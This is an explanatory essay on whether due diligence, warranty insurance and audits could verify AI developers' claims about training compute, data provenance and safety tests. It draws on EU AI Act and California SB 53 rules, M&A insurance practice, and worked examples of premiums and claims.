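# Whether private insurance and due diligence can verify claims about AI training

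## Which claims about AI training matter, and why can outsiders not check them?

The buyer of a company can protect itself against false statements by the seller through due diligence and warranty insurance. Due diligence is the buyer's own investigation before the purchase. Warranty insurance pays the buyer if a representation, a statement of fact by the seller in the sale contract, turns out to be false. Companies that train AI models also make statements that outsiders mostly have to take on trust, and some researchers think similar commercial tools could keep those statements honest. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) name insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence as market mechanisms that could govern AI alongside regulation. They expect insurance to make "safety-washing" less appealing.

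Whether private insurance and due diligence can verify a claim about AI training depends a good deal on the claim. The claims that matter here are about how much computing went into a model, where its training data came from, and how its developer tested it for safety.

### A compute total

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) work through the example of an unnamed language model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Its developer stated that training took 370,000 hours of processor time on H100 chips, a common type of AI processor. The formula is

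C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that peak the chips actually reached. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, the total comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone can look up the peak speed. The chip-hours rest on the developer's word, and the utilisation is a guess.

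Some legal duties depend on the total compute used in training. Under the EU AI Act, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

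Customers also need to know how much compute was used to train a model. Under the EU's interpretation, a company that further trains someone else's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The company cannot calculate that threshold without the original figure.

Reported computing totals can also be imprecise. The European Commission accepts any estimation method that is, in the provider's "best judgement", accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model whose true total is just above the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The two laws also count computing differently, so the same model can have a different total under each. The EU total includes the computing used to generate non-public synthetic training data, including discarded samples, while SB 53 lists the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning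 and other material modifications but does not mention synthetic data.

The EU threshold may also change. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite pressure from experts and governments.

### A statement about data provenance

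Data provenance means where training data came from and what right the developer had to use it. A typical claim is that a model was trained on Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), licensed books, and data from the developer's own users.

Copyright holders have the most obvious interest in knowing what a model was trained on, since they cannot enforce a right without knowing that someone used their work. Investors and acquirers also care, because whoever buys a developer may take on its lawsuits. Businesses that build products on a model depend on its provider to tell them where the training data came from, and the AI Act requires the provider to do so.

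The Act requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The official template for the summary covers the provider and model, the data sources (public, private, scraped, user-supplied, synthetic) and how the provider processed the data.

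Compliance started slowly. Blankvoort and colleagues at the AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group, searched exhaustively in January 2026 and found five summaries. By early December, the lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Small open developers such as Pleias get A grades, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta get C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

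The low grades reflect missing details. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers name Common Crawl without saying which version, so nobody can look up which pages were in it. The template asks for the domains providers crawled, but none had listed specific websites. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, yet the lab found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary.

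California has a separate training-data law. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic under that law also gave only broad descriptions.

Regulators will not fill all of this gap. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can verify that a provider has complied, but the Commission does not plan to audit the content of training data, according to the law firm WilmerHale's commentary, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The office has begun to make formal requests for information, though, the first of which Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates to 24 August 2026.

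### A report of safety tests

Suppose a developer reports that it tested, before release, whether its model could give expert-level help with making a biological weapon. It says the model stayed below the level the company treats as dangerous. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of such assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part, by the day they release the model. The EU requires evaluations, including adversarial testing, for every model in its systemic-risk class.

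Important decisions can depend on the results of these assessments. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it reviews the assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to know that a company's promised safeguards exist. A hospital that adopts a model, for instance, has little besides the developer's report to rely on.

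### Why the evidence is out of reach

All three claims concern events inside a company. The developer keeps the logs of chip use, the data files and the test records on its own systems or on rented ones it controls, and outsiders usually see only what it chooses to publish.

Developers have good reasons for some of the secrecy. Full details of the training data would help competitors, and full details of a bioweapons test might help someone build the weapon. Brundage and colleagues call many of the relevant details "legitimately confidential" and add that interpreting them takes expertise. SB 53 also lets developers redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they give reasons and keep the full text for five years. The evidence should therefore survive for a while, but the developer whose claim is in doubt is the one who keeps it.

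The finished model is a poor substitute for those records. For example, the compute used to train many language models is approximately six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in training. An outsider who has a copy of the model can count its parameters but not the tokens it was trained on. Among the examples in the European Commission's guidelines, a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, and one with 600 million took 1.3 × 10²³. The smaller model needed nearly twice the compute because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens instead of 3.3 trillion. If a company keeps its model on its own servers, outsiders cannot count the parameters either.

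A model may recite a passage it learned in training, which is some evidence of what was in the data, but failure to recite a passage does not show that it was absent. Outsiders can check claims about safety tests a little better, by running a similar test on the released model. That still would not show the exact conditions of the original test or, as Brundage and colleagues stress, whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

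California's legislators seem to have recognized this problem, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and aim for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Outsiders cannot currently verify whether a model's training crossed the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### What a developer did, and what it did not do

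Each of the claims covers both what the developer did and what it did not do, and these two parts need very different evidence.

| Claim | Positive part | Negative part |
|---|---|---|
| Compute total | These runs used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No other run contributed to the model |
| Data provenance | We trained on these licensed books | We trained on no pirated ones |
| Safety tests | We ran this test, with this result | We left out no test with a worse result |

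A licence, an invoice or a server log can be strong evidence for a positive claim. A negative claim covers everything the company did, so no single document can prove it, though one can refute it. False negative claims therefore tend to come out through a leak, a lawsuit or a former employee. SB 53 relies on such disclosures. It bars developers from using contracts to stop staff who work on critical safety risks from reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, and from punishing those who do.

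*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction for governments that want to check each other's AI projects. It distinguishes checking that *declared* uses of chips were as described from checking that there were no *undeclared* uses. To rule out undeclared uses, an inspector must account for all the work that known data centres did and also rule out hidden ones. The tools it considers include hardware attestation, in which a chip, or a device attached to it, produces signed statements about what the chip ran. Much of the technology for these tools does not exist yet.

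The consequences mostly depend on the negative part of a claim, which concerns what the developer did not do. A developer that used no more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train its model avoids the EU's systemic-risk duties, unless the Commission designates the model anyway. An acquirer worries about pirated books in the training data, and genuine licences for other books would do little to reassure it.

### Detect, deter, compensate

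An arrangement can deal with a doubtful claim in three ways. It can detect a falsehood before anyone relies on it, as when a buyer's lawyers ask for a licence and the seller has none. It can deter false claims by making them cost more than they earn. It can also compensate anyone who relied on the claim and lost money.

Assurance, meaning justified confidence that a claim is true, comes only from detecting or deterring false claims. An acquirer that collects $50 million because the training data turned out to be stolen may be no worse off, but the payment gave nobody a reason to believe the claim while it still mattered. It also does nothing for the writers whose books were used or for a regulator who let the model onto the market. Insurance, due diligence, attestation and audits (independent examinations with access to non-public information) can therefore verify a claim only to the extent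 that they detect or deter false ones.

Deterrence in turn needs some detection. If a false claim brings a gain G, and the company faces a penalty F with probability p, lying is unprofitable only when

p × F > G

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith, and caps the penalty for large developers at $1 million per violation. If the chance of exposure were one in ten, the expected fine for one lie would be at most $100,000, which is very little for a company with revenue above $500 million. The company would also risk reputational damage and private lawsuits. The EU's maximum fine is higher, at €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. But when almost nobody can check a claim, the chance of exposure is close to zero, and no realistic fine is large enough to deter a lie.

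Compensation can also deter false claims if the party that made them pays it. When an insurer pays instead, the deterrent is weaker, and two old problems of insurance arise.

Adverse selection occurs when those who know their risk is high are the most eager to buy insurance. Suppose half of all developers keep careful records of their data and have a 1 per cent chance of a $100 million loss over where it came from, while the other half are careless and have a 20 per cent chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge each developer $10.5 million to break even. Careful developers, whose expected loss is $1 million, will mostly decline. The insurer must then charge $20 million to cover the careless ones who remain, so holding a policy suggests, if anything, that a developer is careless.

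Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A developer fully insured against copyright claims has less reason to check its sources or keep the records that would settle a dispute. Similarly, a buyer insured against a seller's false statements may spend less time looking for them.

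## How do buyers check a seller's claims, and what does warranty insurance add?

The buyer of a private company has much the same problem as an outsider judging an AI developer, because the other side holds the records. But the buyer can ask to see them before paying and walk away if the seller refuses.

*Deal Insurance* (Griffith 2020) was the first scholarly account of how warranty insurance fits into such a sale. Griffith, a law professor at Fordham University, surveyed 92 insurers, brokers, lawyers and other practitioners in 2018 and compared 544 purchase agreements, about half of them from insured deals. The survey did not use a random sample and some of its figures are out of date, but insurers do not publish their policies, so there are few other ways to learn how the policies work.

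Warranty insurance mainly covers purchases of private companies. Public companies already publish audited accounts, and their buyers normally have no claim if they discover after closing (the completion of the sale) that a representation was false, unless there was fraud.

### The buyer's own investigation

A sale usually starts with a confidentiality agreement. The seller then opens a data room, an online archive of company documents. According to Miller's *Rule 10b-5 and Business Combination Transactions*, law firms routinely ask for documents including three years of accounts and board minutes, loan agreements, major contracts, patents, employment agreements, lawsuits, permits, tax returns and cybersecurity reports. The average data room holds 50,000 pages, and a large company's can hold millions.

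Lawyers read the contracts, accountants test the earnings, and other consultants cover areas such as tax or pollution. They usually write a report for the buyer. They also question managers and visit sites. In one deal that Miller describes, more than 460 people on the side of a private equity bidder (an investment fund that buys whole companies) accessed the data room. About 40 people from the bidder's side met some 20 of the target's employees in a rented hotel ballroom.

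An investigation like this can change the price a lot. In July 1983 American Express announced that it would buy Investors Diversified Services for $1.01 billion. Gilson recounts in *Value Creation by Business Lawyers* that the company's investigators soon had doubts, that it abandoned the purchase in August, and that by late September it had negotiated a new price of $773 million. The case shows that a buyer who investigates closely and can still refuse to pay has considerable power. It is not evidence that the seller had lied, since American Express cited problems in absorbing the business.

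The main weakness of due diligence is that most of the evidence comes from the seller. For most of what is in a data room, the buyer can only compare the seller's statements with other material the seller has supplied. Griffith says this of due diligence in general, which is a little too strong, since a soil sample or a bank's confirmation of a balance does not depend on the seller's honesty. Hardware attestation, if it worked, would also be independent evidence.

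Much of that material also contains honest mistakes. Staff wrote the documents for other purposes, and no company spends enough on its records to make them perfect. Miller gives the example of an environmental study of a site that became contaminated after the study. The study is genuine and the seller was right to hand it over, but a buyer who relied on it would be badly wrong about the site.

Correcting the 50,000 pages in a data room would cost far too much, so sellers state in the confidentiality agreement that they do not vouch for those pages. Buyers promise to rely only on the representations in the final contract. Miller argues that this suits both sides, because a seller who declared the whole data room accurate would almost certainly be making a false statement. A buyer who considers a fact important has to get it into the contract as a representation.

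### Why a representation brings out information

In the representations in a purchase contract, the seller typically states that the company's accounts are accurate, that it owns its property, that it has paid its taxes, and that it faces no lawsuits or hidden debts. In one case Miller cites, the representations ran to 22 pages.

Gilson explains that sellers usually gain by being open, because a sensible buyer takes a refusal to answer as bad news and lowers its offer. Griffith gives an example from the economist Sanford Grossman, in which a merchant sells closed boxes of apples and can stay silent about the contents but cannot lie. Buyers assume a box is empty if the merchant says nothing, and that it holds exactly six apples if the merchant promises at least six. So the merchant does best by stating the true number.

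This reasoning is weaker when a seller may have an innocent reason for silence. Gilson concedes that a company may keep quiet to protect its trade secrets, so buyers can't be sure that silence means bad news. Gilson thinks this matters less in a sale, because the buyer can sign a confidentiality agreement. That option also makes trade secrets a poor reason for an AI developer to tell an acquirer little about its training data.

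Companies often do not know what is in their own files, and somebody has to pay for the search. Gilson argues that the contract should assign the search to whichever party can do it most cheaply, usually the seller. The seller has a reason to accept, because every dollar spent on investigation by the buyer is a dollar less that the buyer can offer for the company.

Griffith shows how this happens with a representation that became common after the sexual misconduct scandals of 2017 and 2018. The buyer asks the seller to state that nobody has accused any employee of sexual harassment. If the seller refuses, the buyer may cut its price or abandon the deal. If the seller agrees without checking, it is liable for any complaint that emerges later. So the seller searches its personnel records and lists any complaints it finds in a disclosure schedule, an annex of exceptions to the representations.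 The buyer then knows about the complaints and can adjust its price.

An exception in the schedule removes the seller's liability for that item, so a contract can state that there is no litigation while its schedule lists a dozen lawsuits. Griffith stresses that representations are there to make the seller disclose exceptions, not because they are literally true. Any exception the seller leaves off the schedule puts it in breach, so it has a strong reason to list them all. Schedules can run to more than a hundred pages.

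Outside the United States, the whole data room generally counts as disclosed. The seller does not need a separate disclosure schedule, and a buyer who overlooks a damaging page in the data room has no claim over it.

How hard the seller must search depends on the representation's wording. A "flat" representation is false if a contrary fact exists, whether or not anyone in the company knew of it. Sellers often negotiate narrower wording. In the harassment example, from the 2018 agreement to sell the property company Forest City, the final version covered only allegations that the company knew of, from the previous five years, against senior vice presidents and above.

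Limiting a representation to the seller's actual knowledge can defeat its purpose, because the executives named in the contract are then safer if they don't investigate. Many contracts therefore use constructive knowledge, which includes what those executives would have learned through reasonable inquiry. Between 77 and 79 per cent of the agreements Griffith examined used this standard, whether or not the deal was insured.

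Representations therefore partly address the problem of negative claims. An unqualified representation that a developer trained its model on no pirated books gives the developer a reason to search its own files before signing, although the search cannot find records that nobody kept. A representation limited to the actual knowledge of three executives would achieve much less, because it could be true even if the company's engineers had downloaded a pirate library.

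### Indemnity and escrow

If the buyer learns before closing that a representation is false, it can often cancel the purchase. After closing, the buyer's usual remedy is the indemnity, the seller's promise to compensate the buyer.

An indemnity works rather like an insurance policy issued by the seller. It has a cap, a minimum loss below which the seller owes nothing, and an expiry date, often twelve to eighteen months after closing. Part of the price may also go into escrow, where a bank holds it until both sides agree to release it or a court orders its release. In the uninsured deals in Griffith's sample, the median cap was 10 per cent of the price and the median escrow was 6 per cent. For a $500 million company, that would mean a cap of $50 million, with $30 million of it in escrow.

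Indemnities allow buyers to investigate less. In a 2007 case that Griffith quotes, a Delaware judge reasoned that a buyer with good representations has less need to verify everything itself, because it can sue if they are false. But Griffith thinks more investigation cannot replace the seller's liability, because liability is what makes the seller's evidence believable.

Sellers dislike indemnities because they want to keep the sale proceeds. This is especially true of private equity funds, which have to return the proceeds to their own investors. Warranty insurance lets sellers keep or distribute the money because the buyer can claim against an insurer instead.

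### From quote to signed policy

Warranty insurance grew out of tax policies that insurers sold in London in the 1980s. It reached the United States in the 1990s but sold poorly, partly because insurers insisted on repeating the buyer's investigation, which took weeks or months and hindered the sale. Insurers then began relying on the buyer's investigation instead, and sales grew quickly from about 2013. By 2017, the lawyers in Griffith's survey used warranty insurance in about half their deals.

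Warranty insurance has replaced the seller's indemnity altogether in many deals. Lockton's *Market Update 2025 The Americas Transaction Liability* estimates that 65 per cent of the policies the broker arranged in 2024 and 2025 were for deals without a seller indemnity. In other deals the seller keeps a small share of the risk. Kennedys' *Negotiating transaction documents in 2026* describes contracts in which the seller still covers risks that the policy excludes, or losses within the retention.

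More than nine in ten policies insure the buyer, although the buyer and seller often split the premium. The buyer's broker asks insurers for quotes. Woodruff Sawyer's *Insurance Trends in Private Equity* reports 10 to 15 quotes per deal in mid-2025. The buyer picks one insurer and pays it an underwriting fee, most of which goes to the insurer's outside lawyers.

Those lawyers get access to the data room and, more importantly, to the reports the buyer's specialists wrote. They read the reports, look up some of the underlying documents, and question the buyer's team on a call that typically lasts about two hours. The process can take two weeks, but insurers often finish it over a weekend.

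The insurer seldom investigates the company directly. In Griffith's survey, 74 per cent of those who answered said insurers never get direct access to the seller, and 23 per cent said they sometimes do. Insurers at least occasionally ask for documents that aren't in the data room, but their aim is to find gaps in the buyer's work. One broker described this as "diligencing the diligence done by the buyer".

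When an insurer finds a problem or a gap in the buyer's investigation, it usually excludes it from coverage. Of the respondents Griffith asked, 79 per cent said that what insurers learn in their review is much more likely to lead to an exclusion than to a change in the premium, and the rest said somewhat more likely. An insurer may exclude a problem because the buyer has already found it, or a whole subject because the buyer did not investigate it properly. Lockton reports, for example, that some insurers exclude copyright infringement when the target has trained its own AI model on public data.

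The insurer can also narrow a representation for the purposes of the policy without changing the contract. For example, it might treat an unqualified statement as limited to the seller's knowledge. The insurer then covers only the narrow version, while the seller, if it gave any indemnity, remains bound by the broad one.

Warranty insurance therefore adds a second reviewer, the insurer, who has money at stake and experience of many other deals. Brokers told Griffith that they advise clients to commission thorough written reports to avoid exclusions, so expecting the insurer's review can lead a buyer to check more carefully, though this doesn't show that insurance makes buyers more careful overall. But if the seller has fooled the buyer's accountants with consistent false records, an insurer who reads the accountants' report will probably be fooled too.

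The insurer's conclusions are also private, and they are about what it is willing to cover. If the policy excluded data rights, the buyer would learn that the insurer was uneasy about covering them, but not whether the seller's statement was false. Customers and regulators would normally not see the exclusion.

### What the policy covers

The policy generally covers any false representation in the purchase contract, apart from the exclusions, and the insurer measures the loss as the contract does. The usual limit is 10 per cent of the purchase price, because insurers designed the product to replace the traditional indemnity and escrow.

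Lockton puts the usual retention at 0.45 to 0.60 per cent of the company's value, falling later to 0.30 to 0.40 per cent. Griffith says the drop usually comes a year after closing. If the seller gives no indemnity, the buyer bears the whole retention. In the older arrangement, the buyer and seller often split it.

Cover normally lasts three years for general representations, such as those about accounts or contracts. It often lasts six years for "fundamental" ones, such as the seller's legal right to sell the company. Brown & Brown's *2026 Market Trends* reports that buyers can pay extra for six years of cover on all representations. Even the three-year period is about twice as long as a typical seller's indemnity.

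A claim begins when the buyer discovers that a seller's statement may have been false and notifies the insurer. Lockton advises clients to notify the insurer promptly, even before they have all the facts. The insurer then has to work out whether the statement was false at signing or closing, whether the buyer's team already knew, and how much the buyer lost.

Most insurance claims in Griffith's data arose within eighteen months of closing, often after the buyer's first audit. By then the buyer owns all the records and employs the people who wrote them, so it can find things that no data room would have shown. An audit at this stage is probably the most effective check in the process, though it comes after the buyer has paid. A customer or regulator relying on an AI developer's claims never gets the same access to records and staff.

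### A $500 million purchase

Suppose a buyer pays $500 million for a company that reports annual earnings of $50 million, a price of ten times earnings. The buyer takes out a policy with a $50 million limit.

The Baldwin Group's *2026 Transactional Liability mid-year state of the market* (2026) puts the rate on line, which is the premium divided by the limit, at 3.25 to 3.50 per cent for most deals. At 3.4 per cent, the premium on a $50 million limit is $1.7 million. A year earlier, Woodruff Sawyer was seeing rates of 2.35 to 2.75 per cent. Marsh (2026) reports that average North American rates rose 16 per cent in 2025, after falling 14 per cent in 2024.

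A retention of 0.5 per cent comes to $2.5 million. This is within Lockton's range, although the Baldwin Group notes that deals above $250 million can get materially lower retentions.

The seller represented that its accounts were accurate. After closing, the buyer's auditors find that the accounts left out $3 million of costs that recur every year. True earnings were $47 million, so at ten times earnings the company was worth $470 million and the buyer overpaid by $30 million. The insurer pays

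payment = the smaller of (loss − retention) and the limit

which is $30 million minus $2.5 million, or $27.5 million.

The result changes a good deal with the terms and the facts. The table assumes that the seller gave no indemnity.

| Case | Buyer overpaid by | Insurer pays | Buyer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $30m | $27.5m | $2.5m |
| Retention has dropped to 0.35 per cent | $30m | $28.25m | $1.75m |
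| Retention "tips to nil" | $30m | $30m | $0 |
| Hidden costs were $6m a year | $60m | $50m | $10m |
| Contract rules out damages based on a multiple of earnings | $30m | $0.5m | $29.5m |
| A member of the buyer's team knew | $30m | $0 | $30m |

If a retention tips to nil, the insurer covers a loss from the first dollar once the loss exceeds the retention. Proskauer's *Entering 2026 from a Position of Strength* describes such terms as widely available.

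The payout depends far more on whether the buyer can claim a multiple of the missing earnings than on the retention. If the buyer cannot, its recognised loss in this example is one year's missing earnings, or $3 million, and the insurer pays only $500,000. In Griffith's larger example, a buyer who paid twelve times earnings could claim $120 million for a $10 million shortfall.

Insurers used to exclude claims for loss of value routinely. By 2018 they had compromised: if the purchase contract did not mention loss of value, the policy did not either, and the buyer could argue for it. Buyers and sellers adapted their contracts. In Griffith's sample, 86 per cent of the contracts in insured deals did not mention loss of value, compared with 71 per cent in uninsured ones. The buyer in the example could therefore probably claim the full $30 million, but it would still have to show that it had set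 its price at ten times earnings and that the missing costs recur.

Insured contracts are also more likely to contain a "materiality scrape", a clause that deletes words such as "material" from the representations when the parties work out whether one was false or how much the buyer lost. With a full scrape, any inaccuracy, however small, counts as a breach. About 78 per cent of insured deals with an indemnity had a scrape, against 63 per cent of uninsured deals. Griffith infers that sellers accept more liability in the contract when an insurer will be paying.

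### When the insurer can refuse to pay, or recover what it paid

The insurer's main defence is that the buyer already knew a representation was false. A standard policy from AIG, a leading insurer in this market, excludes any false representation if a member of the deal team had "actual knowledge" of it before the policy began. The deal team includes everyone who conducted or reviewed the investigation or negotiated the contract, and Griffith takes this to include outside lawyers, bankers and accountants. On that reading, a buyer cannot protect its cover by having its accountant withhold a problem from it.

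An insurer can take the more drastic step of rescission, which cancels the policy altogether, if the policyholder gave it false information about something important, even innocently. But the policyholder is normally the buyer, and the policy exists to cover the seller's false statements, so those are not grounds for rescission. A broker told Griffith that rescission never happens in warranty insurance.

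Subrogation is the insurer's right to pursue the seller after paying the buyer. In practice, insurers can do this only if the seller committed fraud, and they rarely do it even then. In the survey, 83 per cent of respondents had never been involved in a case where an insurer asserted the right. The respondents who had been involved in such a case said there was clear evidence of fraud or other deliberate wrongdoing. Fourteen respondents had seen a party ask the insurer to waive the right, and six had seen an insurer use it.

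Competition explains much of this restraint. With more than twenty insurers in the market, brokers can easily leave one that fights claims. Griffith thinks insurers might still use the defences to negotiate lower settlements, but doubts that they press them hard. Griffith was writing in 2018, when cover was cheap and insurers were eager to sell it. They may be less accommodating now, since the Baldwin Group reports that underwriters have begun to push back on some terms after recent claims.

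In the $500 million example, the seller keeps the extra $30 million unless the insurer can prove that the seller left out the costs through fraud rather than by honest mistake. Without that proof, the buyer loses $2.5 million and the insurer loses $27.5 million less its premium.

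## How do insurers price a claim they cannot check, and does the price show whether it is true?

The insurer in the $500 million purchase set its premium without knowing whether the seller's accounts were accurate. It did not need to know, because an insurer that sells hundreds of policies only has to estimate its total payout across them.

### One price for many deals

A premium has to cover the average loss on policies of that kind and leave something over:

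premium = expected loss + costs + profit

The costs include brokers' commissions, taxes and the work of reviewing each deal. *CS26*, a set of slides for the Casualty Actuarial Society (DeMartini, Doebele and Ramotar, 2021), shows how insurers compare premiums with losses. A $50 million limit at a rate on line of 3 per cent brings in $1.5 million, so it takes about 33 such premiums to pay for one full loss, before any costs. For a very large deal with $1 billion of cover and a premium of about $16 million, it takes more than 62.

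Insurers did well at first. They paid out less than 40 per cent of their premiums in claims, which attracted competitors, and rates fell.

Insurers adjust the average for the target's sector, the size of the deal and the kind of seller. They also learn something about the particular company, mostly from the buyer's investigators. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, are further removed from the company. DeMartini and colleagues, two of whom work for reinsurers, write that reinsurers "diligence the diligence of the diligence". A reinsurer may not receive the names of the deals it covers.

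A buyer can learn little about any single statement from a price like this, because one premium covers every representation in the contract, from tax returns to patents. The buyer of an AI developer would see no separate price for the statement that the company trained on no pirated books. If the insurer's lawyers became suspicious of that statement, they would probably exclude it from coverage, and the premium would not reflect it at all.

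Tax insurance comes closer to pricing a single statement. It covers one known tax position, and the insurer relies on an outside lawyer's opinion of how likely that position is to survive a challenge. DeMartini and colleagues put that likelihood at 90 per cent for a "will" opinion, 70 to 80 per cent for a "should" opinion and anything above 50 per cent for "more likely than not". Insurers can price this risk because they know the facts and are mainly judging the law, whereas with a statement about past training runs, the facts are in doubt.

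Competition also moves premiums. In North America, the rise in average rates in 2025 almost exactly cancelled the fall in 2024. In Asia, Marsh recorded a fall of 24 per cent and then a rise of 8 per cent. Sellers' honesty surely did not change by anything like those amounts. Larger payouts explain part of the recent rise. Recamara's *Euclid Transactional flags rising RWI claims severity in latest report* says that Euclid, a firm that underwrites policies on behalf of insurers, thinks rates are still well below a sustainable level. Euclid would benefit from higher rates, but if it is right, premiums currently understate even the losses that insurers expect to pay.

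### A low premium can mean two opposite things

Suppose an insurer did price a single statement. Leaving out costs and profit, the premium would be proportional to

q × d × L

where q is the chance that the statement is false, d is the chance that someone discovers the falsehood within the policy period, and L is the loss the insurer would then pay.

The table compares two statements, each with a possible loss of $50 million. One is that a company's accounts are accurate, and the other is that no undeclared training run contributed to its model. The numbers are invented to illustrate the formula.

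| | Accounts | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the statement is false (q) | 5% | 40% |
| Chance a falsehood comes out in time (d) | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of an insurance claim (q × d) | 4% | 4% |
| Expected loss (q × d × L) | $2m | $2m |
| Chance the statement is false and nobody finds out in time | 1% | 36% |

The insurer would charge the same for both statements, although the one about training runs is eight times as likely to be false. So a low premium may mean that a statement is probably true, or that a lie would be nearly impossible to detect.

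Waiting for the policy to expire would reveal little about whether there was an undeclared run. If no insurance claim arrives, the chance that the accounts were wrong falls from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, but the chance of an undeclared run falls only from 40 per cent to 37.5 per cent, because an insurance claim is unlikely whether or not the developer lied.

The insurer would not learn the difference from experience either. If it sold a thousand policies of each kind, it would receive about 40 claims on each kind. To estimate q and d separately, someone would have to investigate a sample of deals thoroughly, including those without complaints. The insurer has little reason to pay for that as long as the product of q and d stays stable.

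An insurer would have a reason to examine a statement about AI training more closely before covering it if it expected detection to improve. Suppose a new technique raised the chance of discovering an undeclared run from 10 to 80 per cent while the policies were still in force. The expected loss on each policy would rise from $2 million to $16 million. The insurer could also avoid this risk by excluding the statement from coverage.

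L counts only the policyholder's loss. A false report about a bioweapons test could endanger the public without reducing the developer's value to its buyer. Insurance against the buyer's loss would then be cheap even if the report was probably false and any falsehood was certain to be discovered.

### What one insurer's premiums predicted

The best evidence on how premiums relate to insurance claims comes from Even-Tov, Ryans and Davidoff Solomon (2022), in *Representations and warranties insurance in mergers and acquisitions*. A global insurer gave them data on 1,690 policies it issued between 2011 and 2016 for purchases of private companies. The companies were worth $470 billion in total. The median deal was $120 million and the median premium was $380,000.

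The data also show which policies had led to a claim by September 2017:

| Year of policy | Share with a claim |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 26.6% |
| 2012 | 24.2% |
| 2013 | 23.5% |
| 2014 | 20.1% |
| 2015 | 16.2% |
| 2016 | 11.6% |

Buyers had less time to find problems with the later purchases, so the decline probably does not mean that sellers became more truthful. The rate for the oldest policies is the most complete, and it suggests that buyers alleged a false representation in roughly one insured deal in four.

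Even-Tov and colleagues found that 95.9 per cent of the claims arrived within 24 months. This figure is probably too high for the whole life of a policy, since even the oldest policy from 2016 was only 21 months old when the data ended. The data include only the falsehoods that buyers found, so the figure describes how quickly they found them and is not an estimate of d.

The researchers then tested which factors were associated with a higher premium and, separately, with a higher chance of a claim. They did not know which companies were involved, so they used measures for each company's industry, such as how much it spends on research relative to sales. They measured weak internal controls by how often companies in the industry had flaws in the systems that keep accounts accurate.

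| Characteristic of the deal | Premium | Chance of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Research-intensive industry | Higher | Higher |
| Industry with weak internal controls | Higher | No link found |
| Industry with strong growth prospects | Slightly lower | No link found |
| Private equity seller | Higher | Higher |
| Private equity buyer | No link found | Lower |
| Larger deal | Higher | Higher |
| Country with a common-law legal system | Higher | Higher |

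Research intensity was the only industry measure that predicted claims. Cover was more expensive in industries with weak internal controls, yet buyers in those industries were no more likely to claim. Even-Tov and colleagues conclude that the risks reflected in demand and premiums were "to a large extent, not consistent with the realized incidence of breaches".

But a claim was more likely when the premium was higher relative to the limit, even after the researchers allowed for all the characteristics in the table. They infer that the insurer could recognise some risks their own measures missed. The insurer also charged more to customers who wanted unusually high limits, which is a sensible precaution against adverse selection.

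These findings are compatible, because an insurer can have some sense of which deals are risky while relying on a few industry rules of thumb that don't work. The industry measures are also crude, since a company with excellent accountants may belong to an industry full of bad ones. The absence of links is therefore weaker evidence than the positive result for the premium. All the data come from one insurer.

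The premium predicted claims, though, and a claim depends on much more than whether a statement was false. Claims were more frequent in common-law countries, which Even-Tov and colleagues attribute to more litigation and higher legal costs there. Private equity buyers claimed less often than corporate buyers, perhaps because they investigated better or did not bother with small claims, but the premium did not reflect this difference.

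Even-Tov and colleagues suggest that the insurer may have lacked enough history to notice it. They repeat an underwriter's story about an insurer that sold injury cover for contractors' workers in the Iraq war without any data on injuries in a war zone. It charged a great deal, the contractors passed the cost on to the US government, and the insurer made a large profit. An insurer could presumably sell cover for statements about AI training on the same basis, so the existence of such a policy would be no evidence that anyone had worked out how often the statements were false.

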